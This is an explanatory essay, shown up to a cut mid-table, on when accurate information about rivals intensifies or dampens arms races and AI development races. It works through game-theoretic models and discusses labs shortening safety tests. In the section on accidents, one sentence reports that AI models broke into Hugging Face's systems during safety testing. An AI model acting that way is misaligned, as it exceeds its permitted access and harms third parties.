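# When accurate information intensifies or dampens arms and technology races

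## What rivals can know about each other, and why it matters

In an arms race, two or more rivals add weapons in response to each other. In a technology race, rivals compete to be first with a new technology, and they can gain speed by giving up safety. Rivals in both kinds of race act on their beliefs about each other's strength, aims and recent actions. Economists and scholars of international relations disagree about whether more accurate beliefs dampen or intensify these races.

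The political scientist Huntington (1958) recounts in *Arms Races* that in 1909 the British government suspected Germany of building more warships than it had announced. Britain built four extra battleships of the new Dreadnought type as a "contingency", but later revelations proved the fear groundless. On this account, an accurate count of German ships would have spared Britain the expense.

A company that develops advanced AI models may cut its safety tests if it learns, correctly, that a rival is only a few weeks behind, because each week of testing is a week in which it could lose its lead. In that case, accurate information causes the harm. The documented cases are less clear. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. Testers had days for a new model, compared with six months for the earlier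 GPT-4. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cited sources who said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, and Fortune (2025) reported that he moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other projects. But an OpenAI executive, quoted in a later Fortune (2025) report, denied that the code red had set the release date of the company's next model, which had been in the works for many months. These reports show that real rivals put pressure on OpenAI, but they don't show how much any particular piece of news about a rival shortened any particular test.

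### Two kinds of race and three kinds of harm

Huntington distinguished quantitative arms races, in which states enlarge the forces they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they replace their weapons with new and more effective types. A technology race resembles a qualitative race, but developing the technology can also endanger the state that builds it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that must choose between the safety of a powerful new technology and their performance in the race for it, where a safety failure may cause a disaster for every state. Models of ordinary arms races usually leave this choice out, since building more tanks of a familiar design carries little risk of catastrophe. Real races can be both qualitative and quantitative. The Dreadnought was a new type of ship, and Britain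 and Germany then competed over how many to build.

People who call races dangerous may have different harms in mind. One is waste, as with the four British battleships. But Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that a build-up can be a state's best policy when its circumstances require one, and that the dangerous races are those in which the build-up suits those circumstances badly, because they make war unnecessarily likely.

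War is a separate harm, and many races end without it. Huntington listed thirteen arms races from 1840 onwards. According to a tally that editors added to a 1987 reprint of his essay, five ended in war, three ended in arms control agreements, and the rest petered out, except for the Soviet-American race, which was still running.

Accidents are different because they can happen without an enemy. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cited the breach as a sign that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear before a model's release, and reported that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks. Whether haste contributed to the breach is a separate question.

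These harms do not necessarily rise and fall together. Evidence that better information prevents wars is not evidence that it prevents accidents, and much confusion about races comes from applying conclusions about one harm to another.

### Capability, intention and action

A rival's capability is what it is able to do or build, and how soon. Its intention is what it wants and would do with that capability. Its actions are what it has done, such as laying down ships, moving troops or training a model. The British mistake of 1909 was mainly about actions, because it concerned how many ships Germany was building. A government can count a rival's ships correctly and still misjudge what the rival intends to do with them.

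Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, classify these uncertainties a little differently. They use "mistrust" for uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and "misperception" for imperfect observation of its actions. Sparta mistrusted Athens if it did not know whether the Athenians wanted to dominate the Peloponnese, or how strong their navy was. It misperceived Athens if it mistook a local commander's aggression for the policy of the Athenian leaders. Grouping preferences with capabilities suits their purpose, but the distinction matters here because news that a rival is peaceful can push a race in the opposite direction from news that its capabilities are nearly equal.

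The remaining category, "misunderstanding", is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived or how much it currently trusts you. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans saw the visit as consistent with the status quo, but China saw it as a major escalation. In such a case, each side misjudges how the other has interpreted facts that neither disputes.

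Information is private if only one side knows it, and public if all sides know it and know that the others do. This mutual awareness matters a great deal in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's study of two peaceful rivals who meet repeatedly and sometimes mistake a friendly act for a hostile one. If such mistakes are public, a rival who has been misread knows it and can excuse the hostile reply, and the two eventually learn to live in peace. If the mistakes are private, neither rival can tell whether the other's hostility is a reply to an imagined offence, and with some probability they fall into permanent conflict.

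Much information about AI is private for a time and then becomes public. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose internal systems stay hidden from rivals for some time after they are built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing can also increase secrecy.

A false belief is also different from uncertainty. Huntington reports that in 1914 the Germans estimated that the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French estimated that the German army had 134,000 more men than theirs. At least one of them was wrong. A government that is uncertain may have made no error. If one rival in four is aggressive and a government puts the chance at one in four, its belief is as good as its evidence allows, even when the rival it faces is peaceful. It may still arm, and a small example shows why.

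### A worked example

Two countries choose simultaneously whether to arm or hold back. The table shows one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones. The structure comes from *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009), but the numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −6 |
| **Arm** | −1 | −2 |

Arming against a peaceful rival leaves a country slightly worse off than restraint would, but the worst outcome by far is to face an armed rival unarmed. A *best response* is the action with the highest payoff, given what the other side does. Here the best response to restraint is restraint (0 beats −1), and the best response to arming is arming (−2 beats −6). A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither side gains by changing its action alone. If we set aside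 random choices, this table has two equilibria, one where both countries hold back and one where both arm. Both countries prefer the peaceful one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all go after it.

Now suppose that neither country knows the other's *type*, meaning a player's private characteristics, such as how averse it is to aggression. Both are in fact ordinary countries with the payoffs above, but each thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other is an aggressive type that will arm whatever happens. If the rival arms with probability *q*, holding back has an expected payoff of −6*q* and arming has an expected payoff of −1 − *q*. Arming is better by 5*q* − 1, which is positive when *q* exceeds one fifth. The chance of facing an aggressive type already makes *q* at least one quarter, so both ordinary countries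 arm.

This is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each type of each player takes the action that is best for it on average, given its beliefs about the other player's type and about what each type will do. Neither country holds a false belief, and each thinks the other is probably ordinary. If both learn publicly that neither is aggressive, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium again. They may still not reach it, because each would arm if it expected the other to.

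### When a rival's toughness makes you back down

That happy result depends on the table. In the general version of the game, Baliga and Sjöström write the advantage of arming over holding back as

*h* + (*d* − *c*)*q*

where *h* is what a country gains or loses by arming against a rival who holds back, *c* is the further cost it suffers if the rival arms too, and *d* is the cost of facing an armed rival unarmed. In the table above, *h* is −1, *c* is 1 and *d* is 6. Whenever *d* is larger than *c*, a country has more reason to arm the more likely its rival is to arm. The two sides' actions are then *strategic complements*: toughness makes the other side tougher. When *c* is larger than *d*, the sign flips and a country has less reason to arm the more likely its rival is to do so. The actions are then *strategic substitutes*, and toughness makes the other side back down. Game theorists call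 the typical case chicken.

Changing two numbers in the table shows how this can reverse the effect of a true announcement. If a country that arms alone gains 1, perhaps by seizing a disputed territory, and arming by both sides costs each of them 10, because it probably means war, the advantage of arming becomes 1 − 5*q*. With the same 25 per cent suspicion, an ordinary country now holds back for fear of war with an aggressive rival, and so does its ordinary opponent. Suppose both are then told that neither is aggressive. In the original table this announcement made peace possible, but here mutual restraint stops being an equilibrium, because each country would like to arm against a rival that is sure to hold back.

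Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, argue that uncertainty breeds fear and triggers conflict when the rivals' actions are strategic complements, but can promote peace by keeping greed in check when they are strategic substitutes. Predicting the effect of accurate information therefore requires knowing which kind of contest the rivals are in, and that is not always obvious even in hindsight. A familiar contrast, which Baliga and Sjöström take from the political scientist Joseph Nye, treats the First World War as an unwanted spiral of hostility and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler. In a later bargaining model, Baliga and Sjöström (2020), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that actions are complements when the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large, and substitutes otherwise.

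In a prisoner's dilemma, news about the rival's next move changes nothing, because each side does better by arming whatever the other does. Some advocates of racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, see the contest this way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that these advocates overestimate the gains from racing, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If the objection is right, it matters what each side believes about the other and whether those beliefs are accurate.

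### Two claims about the truth

According to one tradition, rivals race largely because they misread each other's intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known statement of this view in the 1970s, in his work on the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Each side sees the other's precautions as preparation for attack and responds with precautions of its own. If misreading drives the race, convincing evidence that neither side wants to attack should slow it.

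The opposing claim concerns capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to get there sooner. In the model, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The danger is often highest when all capabilities are public, but this can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability if teams don't much mind losing to one another and skimping on safety gives a large advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are revealed, rivals who discover a wide gap compete less, while rivals who discover they are close skimp more on safety.

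These claims, as stated, do not contradict each other, because the older one is about intentions and mainly about war, while the newer one is about capabilities and accidents. They conflict only if either is treated as a general rule about information, and there are good reasons not to do that. Huntington pointed out that governments can match their weapons to a rival's only if they know roughly what the rival has, so an arms race requires some information about armaments. That counts against the idea that openness always calms rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, on the other hand, gives a reason to want capabilities visible. If firms have agreed to slow down, a long delay before rivals can see a new system lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before anyone responds, which makes cheating more tempting.

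### Advisors who tell each side the truth

The question becomes practical once governments and companies take advice from AI. An *AI advisor* is an AI system that gives accurate information and advice to its *principal*, the government, company or person it serves, in that principal's interest. It owes nothing to the principal's rival. If two competing governments each relied on an AI advisor, scares like that of 1909 would probably become rarer, since each government would have a better count of the other's ships. But in the second version of the worked example, two honest advisors that correctly reported that the other country was peaceful would remove the fear that had kept both countries from arming, and each government would have good reason to act on the report.

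Who knows that the advice exists also matters. If a government learns a fact from its advisor and its rival does not suspect this, the fact is private information. If both governments have advisors of similar quality, and both know this, the same fact is close to public. Two AI companies in that position could each learn that they are a few weeks apart and be fairly sure that the other knows it too.

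## How misread intentions drive arms races, and what the truth about them can cure

The idea that peaceful states can frighten each other into an arms race took its modern form around 1950. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that armed groups with no authority above them never feel entirely secure, and that each group's efforts to protect itself feed a cycle of arming. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time. He wrote of "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that without government, people would live in continual fear of one another.

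Herz and Butterfield disagreed about whether better understanding could break the cycle. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), a study of Herz's work, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. Herz thought two adversaries could come to recognise each other's apparent hostility as a defensive response to their own actions. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) attributes to Butterfield the view that no leader can ever know what is in another leader's mind.

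Robert Jervis then worked out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild, in the book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and the article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In the article, he pointed out that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states have few ways to protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid coasts, intercept trade and cut off colonies.

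### The spiral, step by step

Suppose two states each want only to keep what they have. One of them, uncertain about the other, buys weapons as a precaution. The other can see the weapons but not the motive, and most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence. It now thinks its rival is more likely to be aggressive, so it buys weapons of its own. The first state knows its own purchase was defensive and easily assumes its rival knows this too. It then mistakes the response for unprovoked hostility and buys more.

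Before the First World War, British leaders saw Germany's new navy as an offensive weapon aimed at them, and Jervis judges that they were right. But he finds that they often failed to consider how their own navy looked to German officials, who knew that Britain could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel.

He also cites a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. Two railways would cancel each other out, while a Russian railway alone would leave Britain much worse off, so he favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

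A government can correct errors like these without learning any of its rival's secrets, because it only has to look at its own forces and options as an outsider would. But some spirals may involve no error. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use "spiral model" only for conflicts that misperception fuels, and call spirals "tragic" when security competition itself causes them. Scholars have read Jervis both ways. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, read him as blaming irrationality, since he thought spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, credits him with showing that the spiral has a rational foundation.

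### When a build-up is fair evidence of hostility

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled the rational case in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), where states are either greedy or security seekers. Each state is uncertain about what its rival wants and what its rival thinks of it, so some security seekers are trusting and others are fearful. In one equilibrium, the trusting security seekers do not build weapons, which reveals that they are security seekers. If a state does build, its rival cannot tell whether it is greedy or fearful.

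In a hypothetical group of eight states, two are greedy, three are frightened and three are trusting. The greedy and frightened states build arms, so two of the five builders are greedy. A government that sees its rival build should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is greedy from 25 to 40 per cent. This reasoning is sound, but if the rival is one of the frightened states, the new estimate is further from the truth. Kydd concludes that escalation can rationally provoke fear without any psychological bias.

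By the same logic, a peaceful state can reassure its rival by not building, if a greedy state would not want to do the same. Kydd finds that weak states, and states that stand to lose a lot from arms races and war, are especially likely to reassure this way. The restraint has to carry some military risk, because a greedy state would also be willing to make a risk-free concession.

### Hawks, doves and the countries in between

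Baliga and Sjöström's conflict game shows how fear can spread from a few aggressive countries to a great many peaceful ones. Two countries choose simultaneously whether to arm. A country that arms pays a cost *c*, and it gains *g* if its rival is unarmed. A country that holds back while its rival arms loses *d*, which is larger than *g*. (The letter *c* now stands for the cost of arming itself, and no longer for the further cost of facing an armed rival.)

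| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −*d* |
| **Arm** | *g* − *c* | −*c* |

Each country has its own cost *c*, known only to itself, which covers moral and political reluctance as well as money. A country whose cost is below *g* is a *hawk* and prefers to arm whatever its rival does. A country whose cost is above *d* is a *dove* and never arms. The rest are *coordination types*, which prefer to match their rival. Two coordination types that know each other's costs are in a stag hunt.

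If the rival arms with probability *q*, holding back has an expected payoff of −*dq*, and arming has an expected payoff of *g*(1 − *q*) − *c*. A country therefore arms if its cost is below

*g* + (*d* − *g*)*q*

Because *d* is larger than *g*, this limit rises with *q*, so the actions are strategic complements.

Suppose *g* is 1, *d* is 10, and every cost between 0 and 12 is equally likely. Hawks, whose costs are below 1, make up one twelfth of all countries and are certain to arm. Every country therefore faces at least a one-in-twelve chance of an armed rival, which is enough to make countries with costs up to 1.75 arm too. The chance is then at least 1.75 in 12, which raises the cut-off to 2.31. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 2.73, then 3.05. Each increase is three quarters of the previous one, so the cut-off converges on 4.

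The general formula follows from the country whose cost *x* sits exactly at the cut-off and which is therefore indifferent between arming and holding back. If *m* is the highest possible cost, its rival arms with probability *x*/*m*. Putting this into the limit above and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *gm* / (*m* − (*d* − *g*))

When *m* = 12, this is 12/3, or 4. One country in three has a cost below 4, so each side arms with probability 1/3 and both stay unarmed in 44 per cent of pairings.

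The formula holds only if *m* exceeds *d*, so that some countries are doves. If costs run from 0 to 8 instead, there are no doves to stop the contagion, and each step is larger than the last. The cut-off climbs from 1 through 2.13, 3.39, 4.81 and 6.42, and then passes 8. In the only equilibrium, every country arms. Even if *g* fell to 0.08, so that only one country in a hundred was a hawk, every country would still arm.

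In Kydd's model, greedy states and security seekers are separate groups, so security seekers have no reason to arm once greedy states are rare enough. In Baliga and Sjöström's conflict game, the possible types of country range gradually from hawks to more peaceful ones, and fear spreads from each type to the next. This result requires considerable uncertainty about the size of the rival's costs, and it assumes that knowing one country's cost doesn't help predict the other's. A government that knows its rival's budget and domestic politics well may be able to rule out most of the types through which fear would spread.

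### What happens if types become public

Suppose each country learns the other's cost, and both know this. Any two countries that are not hawks can then stay unarmed. But two coordination types are in a stag hunt, which has two equilibria, so they can also both arm. The table shows how often both countries stay unarmed in each case.

| Range of costs | Types private | Types public, peaceful equilibrium | Types public, coordination types arm against each other |
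|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 44% | 84% | 28% |
| 0 to 8 | 0% | 77% | 0% |

Accurate information helps greatly if the countries then coordinate on peace, especially where they had all armed out of fear. But the benefit depends on what each country expects the other to do with the information. When costs run up to 12, coordination types that recognise each other and arm anyway do worse than they did under uncertainty, when the more reluctant of them held back because most possible rivals would hold back too.

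Peace is the more likely result when both countries prefer it and each knows the other does. But the last column is a warning for rivals with a long history of conflict, because each may accept that the other doesn't want to attack and still expect it to arm.

Reducing *d* helps without any new information. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with a stable political system and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria lay among strong powers and could not safely wait, so it interfered in its neighbours' affairs to protect itself. In the conflict game with costs from 0 to 8, halving *d* from 10 to 5 lowers each country's chance of arming from 100 to 25 per cent, so both stay unarmed in 56 per cent of pairings.

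### Talk that costs nothing

Countries would learn nothing by simply telling each other their types. Such statements are *cheap talk*, messages that a country can send without penalty and that the receiver cannot verify. Every country wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so a hawk would also claim to be peaceful. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes communication particularly difficult in a stag hunt.

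Baliga and Sjöström found a way round the objection. A coordination type wants an unarmed rival, but it also wants to know what the rival will do so that it can do the same. This second wish is strongest in countries of middling toughness. In their equilibrium, each country calls itself either Hawk or Dove before it acts:

- Peaceable countries say Dove, and so do very tough ones, which include all the true hawks. Fairly tough countries say Hawk.
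- If both say Hawk, each knows that the other is not a true hawk, and both hold back.
- If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both arm.
- If both say Dove, peaceable countries hold back and very tough ones arm.

A fairly tough country that says Hawk makes its rival more likely to arm, but it also learns exactly what the rival will do. Once fairly tough countries have identified themselves, fear of very tough countries no longer spreads through them to peaceable ones. A peaceable country that hears Dove knows that its rival is either peaceable or very tough, and it risks not arming if very tough countries are scarce. Every country arms without talk, but with talk the chance of an arms race falls almost to zero as very tough countries become very rare.

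The condition that hawks be rare is demanding. When *d* is 10 and costs run from 0 to 8, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give an equilibrium in which both countries stay unarmed 85 per cent of the time if one country in 800 is a hawk, and 62 per cent of the time if one in 80 is. If more than about one in 13 is a hawk, the equations have no solution, so talk of this kind could do nothing in the example above, where one country in eight is a hawk.

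Cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make, can matter in crises too. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models a threatened state that can build arms, change its alliances or strike first, as well as give way or stand firm. It finds that when the state has these options, diplomatic statements can change what states believe about each other's intentions.

### When the rival really is a hawk

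Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a *deterrence model*, in which the main danger is an aggressor that others fail to stop. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, governments in both models adopt policies that lead to war because they wrongly expect the other side to comply. In the spiral model, a government's threats provoke a frightened state, while in the deterrence model, its concessions encourage an aggressive state to demand more.

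Baliga and Sjöström use the messages in their model to interpret several negotiations. In 1912 Winston Churchill proposed a pause in warship building for the following year, but Germany answered with the equivalent of Hawk and the race continued. In 1935 Germany seemed more accommodating and signed an agreement limiting its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's. The British thought trusting Hitler was worth the risk. He turned out to be a hawk who had said Dove, and in 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, described how Germany had hidden its goals from its enemies while it armed. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963.

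The truth about Hitler's aims in 1935 would have given Britain a reason to arm sooner. The conflict game gives a sense of how often accurate information leads a country to arm. When costs range from 0 to 12, a coordination type with a cost between 4 and 10 holds back if it knows nothing about its rival but arms if it learns that the rival is a hawk. This happens in 8 per cent of pairings, and arming is the right response because the country would otherwise face an armed hawk while unarmed. In another 40 per cent, the truth allows two countries that are not hawks to stay unarmed when at least one of them would have armed out of fear.

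A government can sometimes learn its rival's type by showing a little restraint first. Kydd analysed this in 2000 as the *reassurance game*, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe as a security dilemma that the same two players go through twice. Suppose the two countries in the original worked example, with its 25 per cent chance of an aggressive rival, play it twice. Ordinary countries hold back in the first round and arm in the second only if their rival armed in the first. An ordinary country that holds back loses an average of 1.5 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, for a total of 2. One that arms at once loses 1.25, but its rival then takes it for an aggressor and arms, so it loses another 2, for a total of 3.25. Restraint is now the better choice because the country can use what it learns in the second round.

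This works only if aggressive countries reveal their aggression early. One that can wait, as Germany did in the 1930s, may act restrained until it is ready. Even an accurate report of peaceful intentions can go out of date. Jervis stressed that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, so a state that is content today may become dissatisfied later.

### Doubts about what the other side has seen and believes

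The truth about a rival's type removes what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call mistrust, but preventing an arms race requires removing it on both sides. Suppose everyone knows that country A is peaceful, but A strongly suspects that country B is not. A arms out of fear, and B arms because it expects A to. Convincing B that A is peaceful would not stop the race, because A's suspicion of B is what drives it.

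Misperception can revive mistrust after it has faded. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is aggressive, and one friendly act in ten looks hostile from outside. In 100 encounters, it will see a hostile act from an aggressive rival 10 times and misread a friendly act by a peaceful one 9 times. Seeing one apparently hostile act therefore raises its suspicion from 10 to 53 per cent. In the original worked example, a country armed once its suspicion passed 20 per cent, so this government would arm in retaliation against a rival that may have done nothing hostile.

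Better observation makes such mistakes less frequent but also more convincing. If only one friendly act in a hundred looked hostile, seeing a hostile-looking act would raise the government's suspicion to 92 per cent. If half of all friendly acts looked hostile, it would raise suspicion only to 18 per cent, and the government could choose not to respond. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit the political scientist James Fearon with the point that middling signals can be the most dangerous, because they are reliable enough for a government to act on but still often wrong.

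Kydd concluded from a one-shot model that tragic spirals, in which security-seeking states harm each other by mistake, probably make up a small share of conflicts, and a smaller share as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when rivals meet repeatedly. When misreadings are private, and so create misunderstanding, tragic conflict can remain quite likely even as the chance of any single misreading approaches zero.

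Uncertainty about what the other side believes can prevent cooperation even when both sides are sure of each other's aims. Acharya and Ramsay study two states that are unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if it favours attack, and in a stag hunt, where both would like to cooperate, if it favours defence. In one version of the model, one state measures the balance exactly, while the other's reading may be off by a small amount. On a scale where positive numbers favour defence and the largest possible error is 1, a state with a reading above 1 is certain that the game is a stag hunt. If its reading is above 2, it is also certain that its rival is certain of this. If its reading is above 3, it is certain that its rival is certain that it is certain, and so on.

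Acharya and Ramsay prove that neither state ever cooperates, however high its reading. A state with a very low reading knows that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it arms. If states began to hold back at some higher reading, a state with exactly that reading would see an even chance that its rival's reading is lower and that the rival will therefore arm. If those odds are enough to make the state arm, it will not hold back either. The same argument applies at every level, so there is no reading at which states begin to hold back.

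The proof depends on that condition about even odds, because the chain breaks if a state is willing to hold back when its rival is as likely to arm as not. Acharya and Ramsay offer the regress as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how others see them, not as a claim that leaders reason through endless layers of belief. They have the First World War in mind more than the Second. Their result shows why two accurate private reports may fail where one public report would succeed. If both states heard the same exact figure announced in public and it favoured defence, cooperation would be an equilibrium again. Cheap talk changes nothing in their model when only one state can speak and it has a finite number of possible messages. Under some conditions it changes nothing even when both can speak.

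### When knowledge removes restraint

Partial information about intentions can do harm even in a contest that full information would calm. Baliga and Sjöström add to the conflict game an extremist from country A, who knows A's cost of arming and wants A to arm. The extremist can provoke country B with a hostile gesture. Their example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000. Provocation helps the extremist only if A is a middling type that will arm once B feels threatened. The extremist keeps quiet if A is a hawk that would arm anyway or a very peaceful country that would not arm at all.

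B learns something true about A from either a provocation or silence, and in both cases it becomes more likely to arm. After a provocation, B correctly expects A to arm. After silence, B can rule out the middling types of A. Many of those would have held back if there had been no extremist, so the remaining types are more dangerous on average. With *g* = 1, *d* = 10 and costs from 0 to 12, the extremist's presence reduces the chance that both countries stay unarmed from 44 to 13 per cent.

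Full and public knowledge can also remove restraint if the actions are strategic substitutes, as in the earlier example of a disputed territory. The conflict game gives a sense of how often this happens. Suppose a country gains 10 if it arms alone and loses only 1 if it is unarmed against an armed rival, and the cost of arming again ranges from 0 to 12. Under uncertainty, each country arms if its cost is below about 5.7, and both hold back in 27 per cent of pairings.

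Once costs are public, both countries hold back in only 3 per cent of pairings, setting aside random choices, because only a country with a cost above 10 will stay unarmed against an unarmed rival. But as long as the two countries know which of them will give way, both arm in fewer than 1 per cent of pairings, compared with 23 per cent under uncertainty. Most clashes disappear because one country takes the territory and the other does not resist.

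## Mutual optimism, private information and war

In the conflict game, countries arm or hold back, but they don't bargain over what they disagree about. Real rivals can trade territory, money or influence and avoid the destruction of a war. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey studied more than two centuries of conflict to explain why they sometimes fight anyway. He argued that leaders usually go to war with incompatible expectations. According to his publisher, Simon & Schuster, he found that either both sides expected to win, or one expected to win while the other expected at least to avoid defeat. Blainey called war "a dispute about measurements" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1973), and he thought peace comes once the two sides roughly agree on their relative strength.

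These measurements cover much more than troops and ships. A Hoover Institution essay lists seven factors in Blainey's account of relative strength, including the likely behaviour of other nations, unity at home and memories of earlier wars. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the 2025 edition of Blainey's book, gives Vladimir Putin's expectations when he invaded Ukraine in 2022 as a classic example of unjustified optimism. A more accurate count of Ukrainian tanks would not necessarily have corrected those expectations.

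### The deal that both sides prefer to war

Optimism explains why a war might look attractive, but not why the two sides fail to find a better alternative. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) focuses on that failure. War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would gain by agreeing in advance on a division that reflects their chances of winning.

In his model, two countries dispute a stake worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, country A wins all of it with probability *p*. War costs A an amount *a* and costs country B an amount *b*. A therefore expects *p* − *a* from fighting, and B expects 1 − *p* − *b*. A division that gives A a share *x* is better than war for both if

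*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

If war costs each country 0.1 and they are equally likely to win, any deal that gives A a share between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. If A's chance of winning is only 0.2, the range is 0.1 to 0.3. A gets much less, but a deal is still possible because the width of the range is always *a* + *b*, the sum of the two countries' costs.

The result assumes that the countries can divide the stake and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling on war. Fearon thinks both assumptions usually hold. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

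The two countries may instead disagree about the odds. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, it will not accept less than 0.7. If B puts A's chance at 0.5, it expects 0.4 from a war and will concede at most 0.6. No division satisfies both, so each prefers to fight. B prefers war even though it doesn't expect to win, because it rates its chances higher than A does.

No deal is acceptable to both sides when A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than *a* + *b*, which is 0.2 here. If A's estimate were 0.65, the two could still agree on a share between 0.55 and 0.6. Rivals can therefore disagree more about their chances and still reach a deal when war would harm them more.

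If both countries agreed on A's chance of winning, they could again make a deal and avoid war, even if they were both wrong. If both believe it is 0.8, they would both accept any deal from 0.7 to 0.9, and if both believe it is 0.5, any deal from 0.4 to 0.6. But accurate information can move them further apart if only one of them has it. If A's real chance is 0.9 and only A finds out, A raises its minimum demand from 0.7 to 0.8.

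### Why leaders don't compare their estimates

Fearon gives three reasons why leaders might disagree about the odds. Emotion may bias them, and Blainey wrote of moods that had no basis in fact. War is also complicated, so analysts with the same evidence may reach different conclusions. Before the First World War, the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch published six volumes predicting a long trench war. Lehmann recounts that policymakers ignored them, although anyone could read them. Finally, each side may have private information about its own forces, plans or allies.

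Only private information explains how fully rational leaders could disagree, since two rational people with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. But private information can't be the whole explanation, because leaders who know that their rival has secrets should distrust their own estimates, and both sides could gain by exchanging what they know.

Rival countries don't exchange their private information because each wants a good deal as well as a peaceful one. A country can win concessions by exaggerating its strength. It may also hide its strength if revealing its plans would help the enemy defeat them. Japan had this reason for secrecy before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 90 per cent, the two sides' estimates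 of their own chances added up to 140 per cent. In the bargaining model, the extra 40 points rule out a deal unless the two sides' combined costs of war are at least 40 per cent of the value of the stake.

Much of the gap came from information that only Japan had. Japan's intelligence service had given its leaders a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. The Japanese government was willing to compromise, so it had a reason to tell the Russians that they were overconfident. But the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing in detail how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

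A true warning also had little effect in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon shows why such statements have so little effect in a simple version of his model, where A makes a demand and B accepts or fights. However strong B really was, it would say whatever led to the smallest demand, so A learns nothing useful from B's statements and makes the same demand regardless.

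Cheap talk can work in Baliga and Sjöström's conflict game because some countries want to match what their rival does. In Fearon's game, every type of B wants the same thing from A. To convince A, B therefore has to do something that a weaker or less determined country would avoid, such as mobilising troops. Such an action can both inform A and bring war closer.

### Gambling on a cheap settlement

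War can begin even when both sides prefer an available deal to fighting. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar 2011) shows this with a model in which country B makes an offer and country A, whose strength is private information, accepts it or fights. Suppose A wins a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.5 if it is weak, and war again reduces each country's payoff by 0.1. A strong A will accept an offer of at least 0.7, and a weak A will accept at least 0.4. B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak.

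| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | A accepts, B keeps 0.6 | War, B expects 0.1 | 0.35 |

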